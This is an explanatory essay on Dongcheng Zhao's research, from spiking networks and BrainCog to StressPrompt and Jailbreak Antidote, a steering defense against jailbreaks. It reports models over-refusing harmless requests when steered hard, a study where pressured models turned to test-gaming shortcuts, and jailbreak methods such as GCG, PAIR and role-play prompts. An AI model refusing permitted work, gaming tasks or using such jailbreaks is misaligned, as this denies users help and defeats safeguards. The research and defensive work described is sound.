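# Zhao Dongcheng's work on brain-inspired AI and on defending language models against jailbreaks

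## Zhao's training and the brain-inspired networks built up to 2023

Zhao Dongcheng (赵东城), who publishes as Dongcheng Zhao, is a Chinese computer scientist who works on brain-inspired neural networks and the safety of large language models. Zhao earned a first degree in the School of Mathematics and Statistics at Xidian University, then a doctorate at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under Yi Zeng, a professor there. Zhao's profile, *Dongcheng Zhao*, lists an assistant professorship at two Beijing laboratories, the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment and the BrainCog Lab. Both laboratories are connected to Zeng. BrainCog is the software platform of Zeng's research group, and SCAI's speaker biography *Yi ZENG* (2025) lists Zeng as founding director of the Key Laboratory and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.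 More recently, Zhao has become an associate professor at the Academy's Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology in Shanghai, where Zeng has also held an affiliation.

Nearly all of Zhao's papers are joint work, most often with Yi Zeng, Guobin Shen and Yiting Dong. Until 2023 the four worked mainly on spiking neural networks. A different Yi Zeng, who did doctoral work at Virginia Tech, also publishes on jailbreaks, so "Zeng et al." in that literature may refer to either person.

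### How a spiking neuron works

A neuron in an ordinary artificial network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a number. A neuron in a spiking neural network adds up its input over time and sends a brief all-or-nothing pulse, called a spike, when the total crosses a threshold. The number and timing of the spikes carry the information. Much of the appeal is that most neurons are inactive most of the time, and inactive neurons use very little energy on suitable chips.

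The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has one changing quantity, the membrane potential V, which follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −V + I

where I is the input current and τ sets how slowly the neuron reacts. The −V term is the leak: without input, the potential drains away. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and V drops to a reset value.

With τ = 2, a time step of 1, a threshold of 1 and a reset to 0, each step moves the potential V halfway toward the input. A steady input of 1.5 raises V from 0 to 0.75 and then to 1.125, which is over the threshold, so the neuron fires, resets, and continues to fire every second step. A steady input of 0.9 raises V to 0.45, then 0.675, then about 0.79. V approaches 0.9 but never reaches 1, so the neuron never fires.

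That hard threshold makes training difficult. Backpropagation, the standard training method, calculates how much the error would change if each weight moved a little by multiplying slopes along the path from the error back to the weight. But if V rises from 0.75 to 0.76, the neuron still doesn't spike. The slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite, and a single zero makes the whole product zero, leaving no signal for adjusting the weight.

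*Evolutionary Spiking Neural Networks* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey from outside Zeng's group, describes the common way around this problem, the surrogate gradient. (Its first author is Shuaijie Shen, not Zhao's co-author Guobin Shen.) The network still uses hard spikes when it runs forward. On the backward pass, the training program replaces the true slope with a smooth hump centered on the threshold. Suppose the hump is a triangle, with height 1 at the threshold and zero at a distance of 1 on either side. A neuron at 0.75 then gets a slope of 0.75 instead of 0, so its weights are adjusted in roughly the right direction.

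The false slope is only approximate, so it adds noise to training. The program also has to keep track of every time step, which takes more memory and computation than an ordinary network needs. The main alternative is to train an ordinary network first and then convert it into a spiking one. Early conversions needed dozens or hundreds of time steps to match the original network's accuracy.

### BrainCog

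In *Brain-Cog*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) presented an open-source platform for building such networks. Five of the preprint's 19 authors (Zeng, Dongcheng Zhao, Feifei Zhao, Guobin Shen and Yiting Dong) share first authorship. The platform was meant to support both AI models that solve tasks and simulations of real brains. It runs on PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library, and users assemble models from interchangeable parts.

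The first of these parts is the neuron, for which BrainCog offers five models. Two are the leaky integrate-and-fire model and a simpler version without the leak. The other three, the adaptive exponential, Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley models, are closer to biology but require more computation. The Hodgkin–Huxley model tracks the separate flows of sodium and potassium through the cell membrane.

Next come the learning rules. The one that recurs throughout the platform is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, which changes the strength of a connection according to the order in which the two neurons fire. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike. Each pair of spikes changes the connection by

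W(Δt) = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

W(Δt) = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

and the total change is the sum over all pairs. A₊ and A₋ set the size of the changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how fast the effect fades as the spikes move apart. With A₊ = 0.01 and τ₊ = 20 milliseconds, a sender that fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver gains about 0.006 in strength, and one that fires 40 milliseconds before gains about 0.001. A sender that fires after the receiver loses strength. So a connection grows when the sender's spikes plausibly helped to cause the receiver's.

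STDP uses only the spike timing of two connected neurons, without labels or an error signal from the network's output. This makes it biologically plausible but weak as an engineering method, because nothing coordinates the neurons toward a common goal. A variant in BrainCog, reward-modulated STDP, stores recent changes in a decaying trace and applies them only when a reward arrives. The platform also includes Hebbian learning, the Bienenstock–Cooper–Munro rule, short-term plasticity, surrogate gradients and conversion.

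An image must be converted into spikes before a spiking network can process it, and BrainCog has four ways to do this. Under rate coding, a pixel of brightness 0.8 fires with probability 0.8 at each step. Temporal coding gives each pixel one spike, which comes earlier for brighter pixels. Over ten steps, for example, the 0.8 pixel fires at step 2. Phase coding sends the brightness as a binary number, one digit per step. Population coding spreads a value over several neurons that each respond best to a different range.

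The researchers used these parts to build circuits that correspond to 28 areas of the mammalian brain. The circuits are simplified models of those areas. The basal ganglia circuit, for example, is designed for choosing between actions. It consists of integrate-and-fire neurons whose excitatory and inhibitory connections follow the anatomical wiring diagram, and STDP adjusts the strength of those connections.

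The team sorts the circuits' functions into five groups: perception and learning, decision making, motor control, knowledge representation and reasoning, and social cognition. One decision-making network learned to play the video game Flappy Bird. A music network stored 331 classical piano pieces and, given a title, recalled the notes with 99% accuracy. The team also simulated decision making in the fruit fly, working memory in the prefrontal cortex, a cortical column of 1,000 neurons with more than 4.2 million connections, and the whole brains of the mouse (213 areas), macaque and human.

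Zeng and colleagues justify building BrainCog by pointing to gaps in existing platforms. They say SpikingJelly trains deep spiking networks well, but takes its ideas from deep learning and is poorly suited to simulating large functional brains. They describe BrainPy as strong on the dynamics of neurons and networks, but say it neglects the training of deep spiking networks and the modeling of cognitive functions. These are judgments about the scope of competing products. Zeng and colleagues don't support them with measurements of speed or accuracy, but the gaps they describe do explain why BrainCog is so broad.

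The clearest results are for a training method that the group had published earlier and then built into the platform. With ordinary surrogate gradients, the reset after each spike stops the error from passing back to earlier moments. The group added a path that carries the error across spikes, and changed the backward calculation so that neurons that never fired no longer disturb the weights. On DVS-CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes recorded with a camera that registers only changes in brightness, accuracy rose from 71.40% to 77.76% and the average firing rate fell from 0.177 to 0.097. The group estimated that an ordinary network would use 29.5 times as much energy as its own network and 16.2 times as much as the baseline. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy had little room to improve and rose from 99.42% to 99.58%.

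BrainCog also includes an "AI Safety Risks Experiment". The paper's introduction refers to robots passing it, but the agents in the experiment are simulated. A green agent watches two others move. The surroundings then change so that, for instance, an intersection blocks the view and the others may collide. The green agent first estimates what another agent can see by overlaying a map of what is visible from that agent's position on a map of where objects are. A single-layer spiking network, trained with reward-modulated STDP, then predicts the other agent's next action, and a second one labels the resulting state safe or unsafe. The green agent stepped in to prevent the accident only when it had these modules.

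The paper illustrates this with example runs and gives no success rate, so it is more a demonstration than a test. The kind of safety it studies, noticing that someone else is about to get hurt, has little in common with the jailbreak research Zhao took up later.

The journal version of *BrainCog* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) appeared in *Patterns*, a Cell Press journal. Zhao lists a 2023 Cell Press China Paper of the Year award for interdisciplinary science but doesn't name the winning paper. The publisher, year and subject suggest that it was *BrainCog*, but do not confirm it.

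### Evolved circuits

BrainCog left open the question of how the neurons should be connected. Deep spiking networks mostly borrowed their layout from ordinary deep learning, where each layer feeds the next. In *Brain-inspired neural circuit evolution for spiking neural networks*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argued that this layout limits spiking networks because it has few backward connections and doesn't distinguish between types of neuron. Their method, NeuEvo, searches for the wiring instead of adopting the standard layout. Guobin Shen and Zhao contributed equally to the paper.

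The search covers forward and feedback connections between two kinds of neuron. Excitatory neurons raise the potential of their targets, and inhibitory neurons lower it. These combine into four small circuits known from biology. In forward excitation, one group of neurons excites the next, and in forward inhibition, one group suppresses the next. In feedback inhibition, later neurons suppress the earlier ones that excited them. In lateral inhibition, neighboring neurons suppress each other, so the most active one stands out.

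According to the survey by Shuaijie Shen and colleagues, NeuEvo alternates between adjusting the connection weights and adjusting a set of structure coefficients, much as earlier gradient-based searches did. It does not mutate and breed a population of competing networks, as the word "evolution" might suggest. In gradient-based searches of this kind, one large network contains all the candidate connections and blends them according to their coefficients. If three candidates for the same place end up with coefficients of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first is selected. Because the coefficients serve as scores, nobody has to train thousands of separate networks to compare the candidates. NeuEvo adds a biological rule, STDP, which shapes the circuits based on the local firing of the neurons, while the error on the task as a whole helps to set the weights.

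When the coefficients are close together, say 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, picking the largest is not much better than guessing. The survey makes this criticism of SpikeDHS, an earlier method, and it should also apply to NeuEvo to the extent that the two share a procedure.

The survey collects published accuracies, in percent, for NeuEvo and for hand-designed networks. Dspike is a convolutional network, the older standard design for images. The transformers use the attention mechanism that also underlies language models.

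| Image set | NeuEvo | Dspike | Hand-designed spiking transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 96.43 | 94.25 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 77.72 | 74.24 | 78.4 |
| DVS-CIFAR10 | 84.17 | 75.4 | 80.0 |
| ImageNet (much larger) | 68.74 | 68.19 | 79.7 |

NeuEvo beats the hand-designed convolutional network on all four datasets, most clearly on DVS-CIFAR10, where the group's own earlier method had reached 77.76%. It compares less well with transformers, trailing by 11 points on ImageNet, the hardest of the four. Guobin Shen and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on the smaller datasets but only "advanced performance" on ImageNet. They also report results comparable to those of ordinary networks in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards.

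I would be slow to credit the brain-like circuits with all of the gain, and the survey itself supplies two reasons.

It lists no parameter count or number of time steps for NeuEvo, so the networks in the table may differ in size as well as in wiring. A method called STTS, which wires its networks at random without any search, reached 70.79% on ImageNet, two points above NeuEvo. STTS uses different building blocks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wiring, but it suggests that careful selection of circuits matters less at scale than the PNAS results alone would imply.

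Zeng has drawn broader conclusions from the PNAS paper. In a 2023 news item from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *Chinese Scientists Propose Strategy for Studying Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence*, Zeng presents it as an idea for research on general brain-inspired intelligence. In a set of undated slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng asks what people should do about AI that can evolve itself and lists the paper under "Near Term Progress". Beside it, Zeng lists the long-term risks that such an AI might evolve to exploit human limitations, change its own goal, or cheat or destroy humans without their noticing.

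The two halves of that slide are far apart. NeuEvo picks connections for a task its designers chose, and its search cannot change that task. The slide is better evidence that Zeng sees capability and danger on the same line of development in the group's research than that NeuEvo itself is dangerous.

Zhao was first author of a more practical paper from the same period, *Improving Stability and Performance of Spiking Neural Networks through Enhancing Temporal Consistency* (2023), which *Pattern Recognition* accepted in 2024. A spiking network gives an output at every time step, and these outputs often disagree. In the paper, training the network to make them agree raised accuracy on several datasets and let it reach a good answer in fewer steps.

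### From spikes to language models

In 2024 Zhao, Shen, Dong and Zeng turned to large language models, which are not spiking networks. They first studied the effects of stressful wording in StressPrompt, then developed Jailbreak Antidote, a defense that works on a model's internal numbers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state.

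Hidden states for two kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless requests, tend to differ in a consistent way. The direction along which they differ is a fixed list of numbers, as long as a hidden state. Researchers often look for it with principal component analysis (PCA), which treats the hidden states as points and finds the line along which they vary most. That line tracks harmfulness if the prompts differ mainly in harmfulness, but it may track length or topic if they differ more in one of those.

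Adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden state can change the model's behavior without changing its weights. The hidden state h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength of the change. If h = (2, 1), v = (0, 1) and α = 3, the new state is (2, 4), and every later layer computes from it.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse, for example by wrapping a dangerous request in a story. If refusal depends partly on a direction in the model's hidden states, pushing those states along that direction might restore the refusal that the story suppressed. Pushing too hard could also make the model refuse harmless requests.

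## StressPrompt: whether stressful wording changes a model's performance, September 2024

The Yerkes–Dodson law in psychology relates performance to arousal, meaning how alert or agitated someone is. Simply Psychology's *Yerkes-Dodson Law of Arousal and Performance* describes the relationship as an upside-down U. Performance improves with arousal up to an optimal point and drops beyond it, so people do badly when bored or overwhelmed. Robert Yerkes and John Dodson based the idea on a 1908 experiment in which mice learned a habit under stimuli of different strengths.

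In *StressPrompt*, Guobin Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models follow the same curve when a prompt describes a stressful situation. The published scores support a narrower claim. Two Llama-3 models did much worse on a general knowledge test with relaxed prompts than with tense ones, while Phi-3-mini and the Qwen2 models barely changed. Shen and Dongcheng Zhao contributed equally to the paper, and a conference version, *StressPrompt* (2025), appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

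### The prompts and the tests

The team wrote 100 prompts based on four psychological theories. Stress and Coping Theory concerns how people judge a threat and deal with it. The Job Demand-Control Model traces stress to heavy demands combined with little control over the work. Conservation of Resources Theory traces it to losing, or fearing to lose, what people need to reach their goals. The Effort-Reward Imbalance Model traces it to working hard for too little in return. A high-stress prompt based on the Job Demand-Control Model might tell the language model that it has a lot of urgent work and no say in how to do it, while a low-stress one might offer light work and let it choose how to do it.

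Twenty people rated every prompt from 1 (minimal stress) to 10 (maximal stress). The team set each prompt's stress level by averaging its ratings and rounding to the nearest whole number. The raters largely agreed, with an intraclass correlation of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement).

These people rated the prompts but took none of the tests. The paper's subtitle is about whether stress affects language models and human performance similarly, but for human performance the paper uses the textbook curve.

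The team then used each prompt as a system prompt, the text that sets a model's role before the user's first message. They tested seven models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Mistral families, all trained to follow instructions. They set the temperature to 0, so that each model always picked its most probable next token and random sampling could not explain a difference between prompts. The score for a stress level is the average over the prompts at that level:

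P(i) = (1/Nᵢ) × (sum of the scores obtained with each of the Nᵢ prompts at level i)

For comparison, the team also ran two ordinary prompts, "you are a helpful assistant" and "let's think step by step".

### Scores at low, moderate and high stress

The scores of Llama-3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, varied widely with the stress level of the prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 27.5% at level 1, 56.0% at level 5 and 53.0% at level 10. On BBH, a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks, it scored 34.0, 42.1 and 40.2 at the same levels. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, its score rose from 0.04% at level 1 to 2.93% at level 6, then fell to 1.07% at level 10.

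The MMLU scores of five models, in percent, show how unevenly the effect is spread:

| Model | "Helpful assistant" | Level 1 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 35.1 | 27.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 68.5 | 38.3 | 76.4 | 71.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 70.3 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.9 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 81.1 |

Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored between 69.8 and 70.1 at all ten stress levels, slightly below its score when prompted as a plain helpful assistant. Shen and colleagues recommend adjusting the stress level to suit the task, but for Qwen2-72B the best level added about 0.2 points on MMLU.

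The team also reports that models did best under moderate stress on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. Stress made little difference on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can recognize hateful statements, the team reports that performance declined as stress increased, and warns that stress worsens bias.

The ToxiGen scores for Llama-3-70B do not fit that last description. The model scored lowest, 83.3, with the most relaxed prompts (level 1). Its score peaked at about 87 at level 4, then fell about a point and a half to 85.6 at level 10.

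### Whether the models resemble people

Some of the evidence for a resemblance is strong. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score rose about 28 points from level 1 to level 5, while the standard deviation among prompts at each of those levels was under 5. The larger Llama-3 model showed the same rise. Other results show a slight rise and fall. For example, Qwen2-7B's BBH score went from 50.1 at level 1 to 50.7 at level 4 and 49.9 at level 10.

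Shen and colleagues also found that performance on harder BBH tasks, such as working out the order of seven objects from clues, tended to peak at lower stress than performance on easier ones, such as questions about dates. Psychologists similarly think that people need less arousal for complex work. A model that matched people in this respect would be more interesting than one whose performance only peaked at some level of stress.

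But if stress had no effect and the ten scores varied randomly, there would still be an 80% chance of a peak somewhere between levels 2 and 9. The fall at high stress is also much weaker than the rise before it. Llama-3-8B lost 3 points on MMLU between levels 5 and 10, and the standard deviation at level 10 was 7.7. Phi-3-mini's best score on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, came at level 10. The team tested the human ratings for statistical significance but not the performance peaks.

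A larger problem is that Llama-3-8B's baseline score was low. The model scored 35.1% on MMLU with the plain assistant prompt, and with the most relaxed prompts it scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. In *Jailbreak Antidote* (2024), which Zhao and the same close collaborators wrote soon afterward, the undefended Llama-3-8B scored 66.7% on the same test. Even at the "optimal" stress level, the model therefore scored more than 10 points below what it could do without any stress prompt.

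The two experiments may have differed in how they presented the questions. Researchers often put a few solved examples before each MMLU question to show the model what form its answer should take. Without them, a model inclined to begin with a sentence can score badly on questions it could answer, because the evaluation software used for StressPrompt normally grades MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. Perhaps relaxed prompts encouraged the model to open conversationally, while tense ones encouraged it to give only a letter. This is a guess, but it would produce scores that rise steeply and then level off, which is closer to the Llama results than an upside-down U.

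Results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test in which most questions have ten options, also hint at a format problem. Llama-3-8B scored 11.35% at levels 8, 9 and 10, with a standard deviation of 0.00 among the prompts, and also 11.35% with the plain assistant prompt. Different prompts should not produce exactly the same score unless the model's answers did not depend on the questions, for instance because it chose the same letter every time. Llama-3-8B's scores hardly change and Phi-3-mini's range only from 35.9 to 36.4, although Shen and colleagues describe the impact of stress on MMLU-Pro as particularly pronounced.

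The variation within stress levels supports the same conclusion. Llama-3-70B's MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 17 points across the level 1 prompts. Raters considered all those prompts about equally relaxing, so something else in the wording must have affected the scores.

This sensitivity also varies between experiments. In the experiments for *Jailbreak Antidote*, adding a safety reminder to the prompt lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score only from 66.7 to 65.8. Rerunning the 100 stress prompts in that setup, where the model can answer normally, would show how much of the effect remains. If the 28-point rise shrank to one or two points, format would be the better explanation. If the rise stayed the same, it would be much stronger evidence that stressful wording has a real effect.

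The human curve is itself an imprecise standard for comparison. Vas, Phillips and colleagues note in *High and low current perceived stress associated with enhanced emotional mnemonic discrimination* that stress improves memory in some studies and impairs it in others. They found a U-shaped relationship rather than an inverted U, with both high and low stress associated with a better ability to tell similar emotional memories apart.

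### Emotional and pressuring prompts on newer models

The closest later studies use different prompts, so they test the general idea rather than replicate the experiment. The most direct support for a Yerkes–Dodson curve comes from Pasichnyk's *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026). Pasichnyk put 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents into a simulated world where they had to gather food to survive, and increased the pressure by raising the amount of food each agent used per turn. The agents made 11 or 12 trades at the lowest setting, 29 at a medium one and 8 at the highest.

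This pressure came from scarcity instead of wording, and most settings had only one run. Part of the fall in trades also came from a shorter game, since at the highest setting the agents died so fast that it lasted 20 turns instead of 60. Eight trades in 20 turns is 0.4 per turn, twice the rate at the lowest setting and not far below the peak of about 0.5.

Minda Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original question in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Minda Zhao, at Harvard, is not Dongcheng Zhao.) They put a short sentence expressing an emotion such as fear or anger before questions from six benchmarks and tested three newer models. Accuracy mostly stayed close to what it was without the added sentence. It varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion helped consistently.

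They also varied the intensity, from "I am afraid" through "very afraid" to "extremely afraid", and did the same for five other emotions. On medical exam questions, the stronger wording produced only small changes, with no consistent peak. The prefixes express the user's feelings and are milder than a whole system prompt about a crisis, so these results don't rule out a StressPrompt effect, but they make a general law of arousal less likely.

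Their most telling comparison is between adding emotion and paraphrasing. On grade-school math problems, DeepSeek's model scored 95.0% without an emotional prefix and between 94.6% and 95.4% with one. When the researchers also paraphrased the question, its scores fell to between 88.4% and 93.5%, and the other models lost accuracy too. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more than adding emotion did, which fits the suspicion that prompt sensitivity explains much of the StressPrompt result.

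Emotional wording may still matter in particular cases. Minda Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, and it did at least as well as the average fixed emotion on all five benchmarks. Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, found that positive wording made answers more accurate and less toxic but also more sycophantic. Their finding concerns the kind of emotion, not the amount of arousal, which is the subject of the Yerkes–Dodson law. The effect of "state anxiety" on chatbots' performance in different applications is also an open question, according to AlphaGalileo's *ChatGPT on the Couch?*, a March 2025 press release about one study of it.

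Pressure can affect a model's behavior more clearly than its knowledge. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, then sent follow-up messages in eight different tones. The model used language associated with shortcuts in 11 of 20 conversations under "pressure" and in none under "calm". But the "pressure" message explicitly allowed a narrow shortcut. Messages about an emergency or a threatened project, which gave no such explicit permission, led to this language in only 3 and 2 of 20 conversations, respectively, so permission to cheat seems to have mattered more than stress.

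### The stress scanner

Shen and colleagues also looked for stress inside the models. Their "stress scanner" collects a model's hidden states as it reads the prompts and applies PCA to them to get a stress direction v. Each hidden state h then gets a stress score, its projection on that direction:

σ = h · v

For example, with v = (0.6, 0.8), a hidden state of (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 and one of (4, 3) scores 4.8, so the second state lies further along the stress direction.

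The last token of the prompt tracked the human ratings best. The team also plotted the hidden states of the two Llama-3 models layer by layer. The early layers mixed all the prompts together, while the deeper ones separated low-stress prompts from high-stress ones. The team compares these deeper layers to the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain whose activity changes under stress.

A simpler interpretation is that the model has understood the text. A prompt about a looming disaster means something different from one about a quiet afternoon, and a competent language model should represent the difference. Deeper layers would probably also separate prompts about cooking from prompts about football. The scanner also scores the prompt alone, before any test question, so its scores are weak evidence about the model's state while it answers.

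*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) makes it more plausible that such directions can matter, because it reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the strength of an internal signal is a poor guide to behavior. In Usman's experiment, the urgent message shifted the hidden states furthest from the calm condition (by 41.0) but led to few shortcuts, while the message that led to the most shortcuts shifted them least (by 24.1).

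A better test is to add the direction to the hidden states and see whether behavior changes. Shen and colleagues did not do this with their stress direction. Usman tried it with the difference between pressure and calm, using four questions that offered a choice between an honest answer and a shortcut. Adding pressure raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7% in a 2-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 15.8% to 11.8% in a 0.8-billion-parameter model. Four questions are too few to explain the reversal, but it shows that finding a direction is not enough to establish how it affects behavior.

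## How Jailbreak Antidote works and how well it defends, October 2024 onward

StressPrompt identified a direction in the hidden states of language models but did not shift the states along it. Jailbreak Antidote, which Guobin Shen, Dongcheng Zhao, Yiting Dong, Xiang He and Yi Zeng released in October 2024, shifts hidden states along a direction for harmfulness. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In the team's own tests, the method blocked most jailbreaks on every model and added almost no computation. Other teams later confirmed that it helps, but measured much smaller gains on some models and a clear loss of helpfulness.

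Other researchers were already steering models in this way. The team cites as an inspiration representation engineering, an approach to reading and changing a model's internal representations that Andy Zou and colleagues set out in 2023. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal. Sheng, Shen and colleagues explain in *AlphaSteer* (2025) that researchers usually compute that direction by averaging the hidden states of prompts the model refuses and subtracting the average for prompts it answers. The Beijing team uses PCA instead and doesn't cite Arditi's paper. Its own contribution is sparsity, and it claims that changing about 5% of a hidden state is enough.

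### From a direction to a refusal

The preparation happens once for each model. The team runs harmless and harmful prompts through the model and records the hidden state of each prompt's last token at the chosen layers. The last token follows the rest of the prompt, so its hidden state can reflect the whole request, and the team found that it separates the two kinds of prompt best. The team then uses PCA to find the first principal component, d, at each layer. These prompts include no jailbreaks and come from a different dataset than the test prompts.

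Next, the team keeps the 5% of entries in d with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, so about 205 survive. When a user's prompt arrives, the program changes the last token's hidden state to

h′ = h + α(d ⊙ m)

where m is a list of ones and zeros that marks the surviving entries, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and α sets the strength.

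Jailbreak Antidote shifts the model's hidden states toward those of plainly harmful prompts. Developers train chat models to refuse recognizably harmful requests, so these states lead to refusal. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that the model will answer it. The team plotted the hidden states of prompts from two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B: GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to the request, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites it. In the deeper layers, these states lie between those of harmless and harmful prompts, so shifting them toward the harmful ones partly reverses the effect of the disguise.

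The plots use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and can distort the distances between clusters, so an apparent position between clusters is only suggestive. The change in the model's answers is better evidence.

PCA also leaves a practical problem. It finds a line, and a line has two ends: if d is a principal component, so is −d, and the software may return either one. With the wrong sign, a positive α would make refusal less likely. One remedy is to compare the average scores of the two kinds of prompt along d, and flip d if the harmless ones score higher. *Jailbreak Antidote* doesn't state what rule the team used. Subtracting averages avoids the problem, because the order of subtraction sets the sign. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, settle the sign of one of their vectors by trial, reversing it if it fails to make the model more willing to answer. (Their first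 author is Weixiang Zhao of the Harbin Institute of Technology, not Dongcheng Zhao.)

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose hidden states have six entries and

d = (0.90, 0.05, −0.42, 0.03, 0.08, 0.02)

and a jailbreak prompt produces h = (−1.0, 0.3, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). Its projection on d is about −1.10, well toward the harmless end. Keeping the two largest entries of d leaves (0.90, 0, −0.42, 0, 0, 0). With α = 2, the program adds (1.80, 0, −0.84, 0, 0, 0), which gives

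h′ = (0.8, 0.3, −0.34, 0, 0, 0)

The projection is now 0.88. Two entries have produced about 99% of the shift that all six would give.

Choosing α, the strength of the push, is a matter of judgment. In the team's sample outputs, the model is asked how people in the past sent anonymous racist letters. It answers at α = 0 and refuses at α = 0.28. At α = 0.51, it also refuses to write a letter congratulating a colleague on a biracial marriage.

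### The team's own tests

The team tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and altered the prompts with ten attacks. Five were popular jailbreak texts from the web, which typically tell the model to play a character without rules. The others were GCG, PAIR, a random search for effective wording, and rewriting the request in the past or future tense. The team compared its method with six other defenses, most of which change the prompt. For example, Self-Reminder adds a reminder to behave safely, and Semantic SmoothLLM runs several reworded versions of the prompt and combines the results.

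Here are the average defense success rates for seven of the models, in percent, with win rates on harmless requests in brackets:

| Model | No defense | Semantic SmoothLLM | Jailbreak Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 53.2 | 70.5 (27.6) | 79.6 (52.2) |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.3 | 81.9 (32.7) | 95.5 (51.6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 | 88.1 (31.8) | 99.4 (53.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 86.6 (26.6) | 78.0 (51.9) |
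| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5 | 79.4 (33.9) | 78.1 (47.4) |
| Llama-3-70B | 61.4 | 83.9 (34.0) | 100 (53.5) |
| Qwen-2-72B | 62.7 | 72.3 (30.4) | 93.9 (52.8) |

Jailbreak Antidote had the highest defense success of the seven defenses on five of these models. Semantic SmoothLLM beat it on Llama-3.1-8B and narrowly on Gemma-2-9B, but gave much worse answers to harmless requests. Jailbreak Antidote also improved defense success on models that other researchers had already trained to resist attacks, raising it from 64.2% to 83.6% on one such version of Gemma-2-9B.

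The results for the other two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B, are of little use. The main table gives both the same eight defense success rates, down to the decimal, and their win rates differ in only one place, by 0.1. Two models from different companies are unlikely to match that closely, so one row is probably a copying error.

The scoring was lenient toward every defense. Llama-3-70B rated each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful jailbreak, so a 9 counted as a successful defense. Llama-3-70B was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers.

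The choice of α is more questionable. For each model, the team looked for the range in which answers stayed coherent and tried 20 values within it. The range was −0.6 to 0.6 for Llama-3-8B and −12 to 16 for Gemma-2-9B, so a setting that works on one model may do nothing or ruin the answers on another. The team doesn't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing among the 20 values. If it chose with the test prompts, the results are somewhat too good. That might also explain why most win rates are slightly above 50, since there is no obvious reason for a push toward refusal to improve harmless answers.

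The reported timings support the claim that Jailbreak Antidote needs little computation. Finding the directions took 39.6 seconds for the smallest model and about five and a half minutes for Qwen-2-72B, using one or two Nvidia A100 processors. Answers to harmless requests took 0.97 to 1.04 times as long as without the defense. Under attack, the defended models were faster than the undefended ones because refusals are short.

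For the main comparison, the team reused successful attack prompts from earlier studies, so the attacks could not adapt to the defense. A smaller test held the defense fixed and let three attacks, GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, search for prompts that got past it. On Llama-2-7B, the share of GCG attacks blocked was 46% without the defense and 83% with it. On Llama-3-8B with the defense, it was between 91% and 95%, depending on the attack, so 5 to 9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.6% in the main test. The two tests used different mixes of attacks, but attackers who can keep trying probably do better. All three attacks are general-purpose, and the team leaves defending against attackers who deliberately exploit the changes to the hidden states as an open problem.

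### Does sparsity matter?

*Jailbreak Antidote* makes two statements about sparsity that are hard to reconcile. It states that changing 5% of the entries performs almost the same as changing all of them, but also that changing all of them makes the win rate drop sharply.

Both could be true if the first compares whole curves, with α free to vary, and the second compares results at the same α. A given α moves the hidden state further when all the entries are kept, so it should also do more damage. If so, keeping only 5% of the entries works partly like choosing a smaller α.

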